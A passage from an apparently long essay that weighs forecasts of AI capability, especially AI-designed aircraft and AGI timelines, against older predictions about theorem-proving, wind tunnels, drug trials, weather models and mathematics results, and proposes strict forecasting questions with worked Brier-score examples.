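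Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was too optimistic. That scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of freelance software jobs that take eight hours. Bouchard would have put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 below one in a thousand, and thought that the lack of a lower option pulled everyone's answers upwards. A member of the LEAP team replied that some panellists believed the slow scenario had already happened. The objection looks weaker after the events of 2026, at least in mathematics, because AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in the slow scenario, but it has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

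### A survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Together they estimated a 10% chance that machines working without help will outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier put the 50% date at 2060.

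The answers depended heavily on wording. When the question was about AI being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. This is strange because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, though some people think the two differ, perhaps because customers prefer to deal with a person. Any single date quoted from the survey as "when AI will match humans" therefore depends on which wording was used.

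The researchers also gave dates for 39 specific tasks. The one closest to physics was working out the equations that govern a virtual world, and it was one of only four they placed after 2033, more than ten years away at the time. Vafa's team tested something similar with simulated planets, and their network predicted the orbits without finding Newton's law of gravitation.

Anandkumar thinks this skill matters less than the survey's late date might suggest. In the Infinite Curiosity Pod's *AI's Role In Physics, Chemistry, and Beyond*, she says AI can rediscover known laws from data, but discovering new ones takes extremely careful experiments. She asks why anyone needs new symbolic equations if a network can learn to predict the behaviour directly. For aircraft she is probably right, since engineers already have the equations for airflow and need faster solutions to them.

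### What individuals and companies predict

People who build AI systems usually give earlier dates than panels do. They know their unreleased work better than outsiders do, and they benefit if investors, customers and recruits believe their forecasts.

**Anima Anandkumar** has made the aircraft-wing argument for more than two years without giving a date. In the Shaastra interview of August 2024, she looked forward to large models that "broadly understand physics" and can also find the best designs. On the podcast, apparently from the same year, she said AI's greatest potential is to replace most physical experiments with simulation. Her example was the catheter, for which she said her team had to go to the laboratory only once, although the published paper describes two rounds of tests. When the host asked for her wildest prediction about AI, she made one about the size of language models.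 Her company sells physics models, so a date would have served as advertising, but her forecast can't be proven wrong without one.

**Yann LeCun** is similarly vague, expecting only that commercial uses of AMI Labs' world models will take years.

Paul Eremenko, a former chief technology officer of Airbus, has given the only schedule that leads to aircraft. In 2025 he told Sequoia Capital that P-1 AI would begin with data-centre cooling systems, which have about a thousand different parts. Each year it would then move to products about ten times as complex, first industrial machinery, then vehicles, then aerospace. An aircraft has roughly a million different parts, three tenfold steps up from a cooling system. That would put aircraft in 2028 or 2029, and he said the company needs no research breakthrough to get there.

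He ends with a narrower promise than the whole-aircraft claim. P-1 AI's agent, Archie, would join an aircraft maker's team as an entry-level engineer and work mostly on variations of existing products, because Airbus seldom designs an aircraft from scratch. He hopes such agents will make up 10% of the engineering workforce in the next few years. He expects them eventually to design things that people can't, but gives no date and says he is reluctant to forecast more than three years ahead.

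The main doubt about the schedule is whether the difficulty grows in proportion to the number of parts or faster. A thousand parts can form about 500,000 pairs, and a million parts can form about 500 billion, a million times as many. Most aircraft parts have little effect on each other, but someone has to know which pairs interact strongly.

P-1 AI also needs a catalogue of component models to build its artificial designs from. Eremenko thinks the catalogue for an aircraft would need 100 million to a billion parts. In 2025 the company was still making these models by hand. At ten minutes each, 100 million of them would take one person more than 8,000 years of full-time work, so the plan relies on automation the company is building. Eremenko added that a million-part system would take more computing than was practical at the time.

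In June 2026, **Jeff Bezos** said in Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* that increasing an existing jet engine's thrust by 10% could take ten years. He said Prometheus is building tools for engineers that will make the "dream-build loop" at least ten times faster. The company had just raised $12 billion, and Bezos had been the largest investor in the previous round. He and his co-founder, Vik Bajaj, would not say when the first product will appear or how they are training it.

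A tenfold improvement would cut the ten-year engine programme to one year, including all the testing. If testing and prototypes take half the time, as Beroz estimates for a new aeroplane, faster design alone could at most double the speed. Bezos's figure is plausible for the work done on computers, but reaching it for a certified engine would also require much faster manufacturing and testing. He says the tools should cover prototyping and production.

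**Demis Hassabis**, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AGI might arrive "in the next five to 10 years" (2030 to 2035). By October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he expected it within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system that passed would have found a new physical law, which is much harder than applying known laws to a wing. It could still lack practical knowledge that aircraft designers need, such as how to make a part cheaply.

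In November 2026, **Shane Legg**, another founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will exist before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The name suggests a low standard, which a system might meet without matching a team of specialist engineers.

**Dario Amodei**, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". This is a weak claim about aircraft design, because almost no humans can design an aircraft. A system could be better at it than 99.9% of people and still be worse than every professional. In March 2025, Anthropic gave the US government a stricter forecast, that by 2027 it expected AI to have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including engineering. If that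 comes true by the end of 2027, AI should be able to do the thinking in aircraft design about as well as the best engineers, though the forecast doesn't cover the testing.

These dates are about twenty years earlier than the LEAP panel's date for AGI. Some of that gap comes from definitions, because the panel's definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every desk occupation at a limited cost. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

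### Questions that could settle the claim

Forecasters could ask directly about aircraft, but they would need much stricter resolution criteria than LEAP uses for drugs. If one significant use of AI were enough, an airliner would count as AI-designed because its wing designers had once used a learned simulator. The three sample questions below use stricter criteria, with one question for each strength of the claim.

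**Analysis.** *By 31 December 2028, will a learned simulator pick the lower-drag shape in at least 90 of 100 pairs of transonic wings with fuselages?*

- The organisers choose pairs whose drag differs by three counts, or about 1%, from a family of shapes that is not in the simulator's training data.
- Developers receive no more than 50 solver solutions from that family.
- The organisers settle each answer with a solver on a fine grid, and check five pairs in a wind tunnel. If the tunnel contradicts the solver on more than one pair, the question is void.

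AeroTransformer's results show why the unfamiliar shapes matter. Its average error was one count on familiar wings and, after training on tens of solutions, 4.5 counts on CRM wings. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a one-count error would give the right answer for about 95% of pairs, and a 4.5-count error for about 65%. The true score could be higher, because errors on two similar shapes may partly cancel.

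**A whole stage.** *By 31 December 2030, will an AI system beat experienced engineers in at least eight of ten contests to design a wing or a compressor blade?*

- Both sides receive the same requirements, including limits on weight and stress, along with the same computing budget and four weeks to work.
- The engineers may use any conventional software, including adjoint optimisation.
- Nobody may change the AI's design, or its simulation set-up, after the contest starts.
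- An independent laboratory builds and tests both designs, and the one that would burn less fuel on a fixed mission wins.

If the two sides were equally good, the AI would score eight or more about 5.5% of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for such a score. The contest would also include a comparison with engineers of known experience working without the AI, which the JARVIS Challenge lacked.

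**A whole aircraft.** *By 31 December 2040, will the FAA or EASA certify a new passenger aircraft, with at least 19 seats, that took people no more than a tenth of the usual design hours?*

- The AI has to choose the layout and produce the detailed drawings. People may write the requirements, review the work and run the tests.
- New versions of existing aircraft do not count.
- Five aerospace engineers with no ties to the company choose a comparable earlier programme before the design work starts, and an auditor checks the hours.

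The limit of a tenth forces the AI to do detail design, where most of the labour is. The date is late because a new airliner can take a decade to develop, so even one started in 2028 might not be certified until 2038. A companion question on whether such an aircraft will first fly by 2035 would be answered sooner.

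## Forecasts that have come due

Eremenko's schedule puts aircraft in 2028 or 2029, so nobody can check it yet. Older forecasts about computers in mathematics, aerodynamics, weather and medicine have reached their dates, and their errors are some guide to how far to trust the new ones. Some of the predicted events had not happened by the forecast date, and others happened before it.

### A new theorem by 1967

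In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk in Pittsburgh with predictions for the next ten years. He and Allen Newell, who both helped found AI research, published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to the copy of the list in a mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it, and a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".

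Some later accounts leave out the word "new", which makes the forecast much easier to fulfil. A program that Simon and Newell had helped to write could already prove dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic, but logicians had known those theorems for decades.

Neither prediction came true by November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years late. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as success. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the argument themselves. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, on its own. If the Robbins conjecture is important enough, the forecast was 29 years early. If the theorem must be as famous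 as the Riemann hypothesis, the forecast was 59 years early. Even then, a person had stated the theorem first, so the computer helped to prove it but did not discover it.

The main obstacle was the number of possible arguments. If a proof takes 20 steps and a program can choose among ten moves at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer trying a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Simon and Newell knew this and gave their program rules of thumb for skipping unpromising moves, but the rules worked only on short proofs. Language models are much better at guessing which step to try next.

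### Computers against wind tunnels

In 1975 Dean Chapman, Hans Mark and Melvin Pirtle of NASA argued in a magazine article that computers would begin to replace wind tunnels within about ten years. The trends of the time made this look reasonable. Peterson and Ballhaus reported in *History of the Numerical Aerodynamic Simulation Program* (1987) that the wind-tunnel time spent on a new aircraft had grown from about 50 hours for the Wright Flyer to 50,000 for the Space Shuttle. The cost of each hour had also risen about a thousandfold, while the cost of computing a given flow fell 100,000-fold between 1969 and 1982.

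Chapman made the case again in a 1979 lecture. Kraft, who worked at the US Air Force's main wind-tunnel centre, reviewed it in 2010 in *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* Engineers had exceeded many of Chapman's projections for CFD, but average tunnel hours per new aircraft had kept growing over those 30 years. The tunnels had also become at least four times as efficient, so each new aircraft was probably getting several times as much testing as before.

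Malik and Bushnell (2012) seem to contradict this in *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D*, where they credit CFD with part of a reduction in wind-tunnel testing. Kraft contributed to their study, so he is unlikely to disagree with them about the facts. The difference is probably that Kraft counted hours per aircraft while Malik and Bushnell considered total use, at a time when companies were developing far fewer new aircraft.

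Whether the 1975 forecast looks right could depend on the measure used. NASA's Langley centre alone had closed 22 wind tunnels since 1980, but Malik and Bushnell blame closures partly on rising maintenance costs, fewer new aircraft, and a decision to charge users for tunnels that had once been free to them. The number of open tunnels would therefore support the forecast partly for reasons other than better computers.

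The forecast did roughly come true for cruise. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, who had both worked at Boeing, wrote in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry* (2016) that engineers now design wings with CFD, confirm them in the wind tunnel and test very few. They date CFD's success with cruise wings to the Boeing 737 models of the late 1980s, only a few years after the forecast's ten years ran out. But they would not rely on CFD alone for drag, because a 1% difference matters so much to airlines.

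But cruise is a small part of what an aircraft has to do. The averaging methods that industry uses are much less reliable when air separates from parts of the wing, as it does during landing or in a hard turn, and faster computers alone don't fix this.

The tunnel also becomes cheaper relative to CFD as the number of tests rises. As an invented example, suppose a tunnel model costs $500,000 to build and install, plus $100 per test condition, while a CFD study costs $20,000 to set up, plus $2,000 per condition. CFD is cheaper up to about 250 conditions, and the tunnel is cheaper beyond that. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan also put the crossover at hundreds of conditions, and Smithsonian Magazine gives the same reason for the continued use of tunnels. A learned simulator could cut the $2,000 to almost nothing, which is a good argument for building one that is accurate away from cruise.

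Engineers also kept asking for more testing and more detailed calculations. The flight-control computers in modern military aircraft need accurate data over the whole range of speeds and angles, so each design needs more tunnel testing. As computers improved, Kraft's centre used the extra power for harder problems. In 1988 it calculated the flow round an F-15E fighter with about a million grid points and no friction, in less than eight processor-hours. By 2010 it was using 30 to 50 million points, with friction and unsteady flow, and still taking up to eight hours.

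Kraft thinks replacing wind tunnels was the wrong goal. Eliminating them would save a fraction of one per cent of the cost of a military aircraft programme. Combining them with computing could save billions of dollars by cutting months or years from the schedule. Much of the delay comes from problems that neither tunnels nor computing catches. On average, flight tests of a military aircraft reveal ten structural flaws, and fixing one can cost as much as $1 billion and take more than a year.

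Engineers designed Pegasus, a small winged rocket launched from an aircraft, with calculations alone and no wind tunnel tests. Its first launches succeeded, but after a later one failed, specialists disagreed about whether the calculations had predicted the rocket's aerodynamics correctly. Pegasus carried no people, so its maker could take a risk that an airliner's maker could not.

### AI-designed drugs in trials by 2025

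Demis Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company under the same parent as Google. In January 2025 he said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. None of the company's drugs had entered a trial by then, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026.

The forecast was evidently about Isomorphic's own drugs, and on that reading his date was at least a year too early, a small error compared with Simon and Newell's. Taken literally, the forecast was true before he made it, because Insilico had already tested rentosertib in patients.

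The delay is also typical of drug development. Before the first human trial, a company has to test the molecule's safety in animals, manufacture it to medical standards and get a regulator's permission. AI can help choose the molecule, but it does little to shorten an animal study that has to run for a set number of weeks.

### Weather forecasting without a breakthrough

In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021), Martin Schultz and colleagues wrote that neural networks might one day make physics-based weather forecasting systems obsolete, but only after a number of fundamental breakthroughs.

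About two years later, Pangu-Weather beat the leading physics-based forecast on standard measures. Its designers adapted a type of network that other researchers already used for images. Most of the gain came from applying known methods to decades of well-organised weather data.

Schultz's team asked whether AI could replace the whole forecasting system, which is harder than producing a better forecast. The whole system includes data assimilation, the step that combines millions of scattered observations into one picture of the current weather. Most AI models still start from a picture produced by a physics-based system. Schultz's team were therefore too pessimistic about accuracy but have not yet been proved wrong about complete replacement. They gave no date, so their forecast can't be scored precisely.

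### Olympiad medals and Millennium problems

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, says that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They worked in teams and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

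One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI expert said 2030. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. According to the institute's later review, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of an AI winning gold by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6%.

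The teams' notes on other AI questions suggest why the dates were so late. One team pointed out that machine learning had often reached milestones sooner than experts expected. Another recorded the opposing view that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years and had often underestimated the difficulties. Simon and Newell's forecasts are the classic example. Caution based on those failures would have led to a poor forecast for the Olympiad.

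The wording of a question also affected the answers. Superforecasters in the tournament gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey straight afterwards, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI strictly, as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour or something equally profound, and it did not pay for accuracy. Anyone scoring the group in 2050 will need to know which question each forecast answered.

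In August and September 2025, just after the Olympiad medals, the LEAP panel made forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81%, while another quarter put it below 30%.

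OpenAI's system proved its result about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, only a year after the survey. By November, Alpöge and Claude had jointly proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both proofs count, though the Riemann proof does so only because the question allowed for substantial help.

### What one outcome says about a probability

On the Brier score, the squared-error penalty for forecasts, a perfect forecast gets 0 and the worst possible gets 1. For the LEAP question about 2030, the median expert said 20% and the event happened, so the penalty is

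(1 − 0.20)² = 0.64

A forecast of 50% would score 0.25, and a forecast of 60% would score 0.16. The superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad question scores 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

A score of 0.64 doesn't show that 20% was the wrong probability. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 20% chance. About 20 will happen, each with a penalty of 0.64, and about 80 won't, each with a penalty of 0.04. The average penalty is about 0.16, well below the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

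The outcome is some evidence for the 60% figure, because it was three times as likely if 60% was right as if 20% was. Someone who thought the two figures equally plausible in 2025 should now favour 60% by three to one. The timing was also more surprising than a 20% chance, because if the experts spread that 20% evenly over the time left until the end of 2030, they gave only about 4% to the first year.

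A run of surprises would be stronger evidence. If five independent events each had a 20% chance, four or more of them would happen less than 1% of the time. But the events in AI forecasts are rarely independent, because a single improvement in language models can bring several results forward at once. The proofs of autumn 2026 are therefore closer to one surprise than three.

Simon and Newell are easier to judge because they gave no probabilities. They said the events would happen within ten years, so a single miss is enough to refute the claim.

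### Forecasts for 2026 to 2030

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out novel insights. He was right about mathematics. But "novel insights" is a loose term, and such systems may have arrived before 2026. In 2025 the AI system Robin suggested ripasudil for macular degeneration, which many biologists would call a novel insight.

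In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said the company might completely fail. OpenAI gave no resolution criteria, so outsiders can only roughly judge whether it met the first goal. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved the Navier–Stokes result, which no human intern could have done. But an intern also has to turn a vague brief into a finished study, and the agents in FrontierPhysics, which worked from such briefs, passed at most 27% of their attempts. Those agents ran on different systems and did physics rather than AI research. The intern goal is best counted as partly met, and the 2028 goal is still open.

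NASA's *CFD Vision 2030 Study*, the best-known plan for aerodynamics, set out what engineers should be able to compute by 2030. A team led by Jeffrey Slotnick of Boeing published it in 2014. One of its test problems is a large-eddy simulation of a whole aircraft, with its engines running, at every speed and angle it can fly. Engineers have made progress towards this. In 2021 Konrad Goc and colleagues used large-eddy simulation to calculate the lift of an aircraft model set up for landing, including near stall. Their results came close to wind-tunnel measurements and took less than a day of computing. Covering every flight condition with the engines running would take vastly more computation.

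Spalart and Venkatakrishnan reviewed the plan early on and were at times more critical of it. They had low expectations of a breakthrough in predicting turbulence, and expected air that separates from the wing to remain a serious problem. They were more hopeful about solvers that average over the eddies. If self-refining grids improved, they thought, these solvers could within a decade handle steady flow accurately without help from the user, even for very complex shapes.

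That decade ended in February 2026. In November WingBench ran a solver of this type without human help, and most of the evaluations failed even though plain wings are simple shapes. The comparison is a little harsh, because the searches favored odd shapes and a company like Boeing may have more robust tools. Still, some of the failed grids only needed more layers, the kind of repair that was forecast to become automatic. On this evidence, the forecast was too early.

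Forecasts about computing power have done better. The experts whose views Malik and Bushnell collected in 2009 relied on a projection that computers would become a thousand times faster within 10 to 20 years. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers ran at 1.76 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in late 2009 and 1.74 × 10¹⁸ in late 2024, almost exactly a thousandfold increase in 15 years. The same study concluded that after another 20 years of such growth, CFD could mostly replace wind tunnels for flight conditions other than cruise, if somebody also developed an accurate way to model turbulence in complex flows. Nobody has yet developed such a model.

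### Does cheap checking explain the errors?

One possible explanation is that people are too cautious about tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, and too optimistic about tasks that need hardware or human trials. The table compares the forecasts with this explanation.

| Forecast | Who made it | Date given | What happened | Quick to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is chess champion | Builders | 1967 | 1997 | Yes |
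| Computer discovers and proves a new theorem | Builders | 1967 | 1996 to 2026, depending on the standard | Yes |
| Computers begin to displace wind tunnels | Builders | About 1985 | Late 1980s at cruise, not yet elsewhere | No |
| Isomorphic's drugs in trials | Builder | 2025 | Missed | No |
| Solvers need no help from the user | Industry specialists | 2026 | Not in WingBench | Mostly |
| Computers a thousand times faster | Projection that NASA used | 2019 to 2029 | 2024 | Yes |
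| AI beats physics-based weather models | Researchers in the field | None, but after breakthroughs | 2022 | Yes, within days |
| AI wins Olympiad gold | Forecasting panel | 2030 or 2035 | 2025 | Yes |
| AI helps solve a Millennium problem | Forecasting panel | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | 2026 | Yes |
| AI has novel insights | Builder | 2026 | 2026 or earlier | In mathematics |

The forecasts about the Olympiad, the Millennium problems, the weather, wind tunnels and drugs fit the explanation. Simon and Newell's forecasts are a serious exception. Anyone can check who won a chess game, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but their forecasts were still wrong by decades. Quick checking helps only once a program can produce good candidates, and in 1957 no program could. The forecast about solvers is a milder exception, because a program can detect a failed grid in minutes, yet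 nobody has made grids fully reliable. Computer speed is an exception in the other direction, since the projection was about right even though faster machines need new chips and factories.

The explanation might still hold for tasks that neural networks were already improving at when people made the forecast. That version fits the table, but only because it was based on the table, and ten forecasts are too few to test it properly. The selection is also biased, since people remember the forecasts that failed spectacularly.

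Who made the forecasts may also explain the pattern. People building the technology made most of the forecasts whose dates were too early, while panels and researchers who had seen earlier promises fail made the ones whose dates were too late. The table can't separate the two explanations, because most of the builders' misses concerned hardware or a technology in its infancy, while the panels were asked about mathematics. A cautious panel's forecast about hardware would help, and Malik and Bushnell's study supplies one. If wind tunnels are still essential away from cruise in the early 2030s, even a group with little to sell will have been too hopeful about hardware.

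Both explanations imply that Eremenko's and Bezos's dates for aircraft are more likely to prove too early than too late. The two men are developing what they forecast, and their products have to be physically built and tested. Outsiders' dates for the parts of an engineer's work that a computer can check may be more likely to prove too late.
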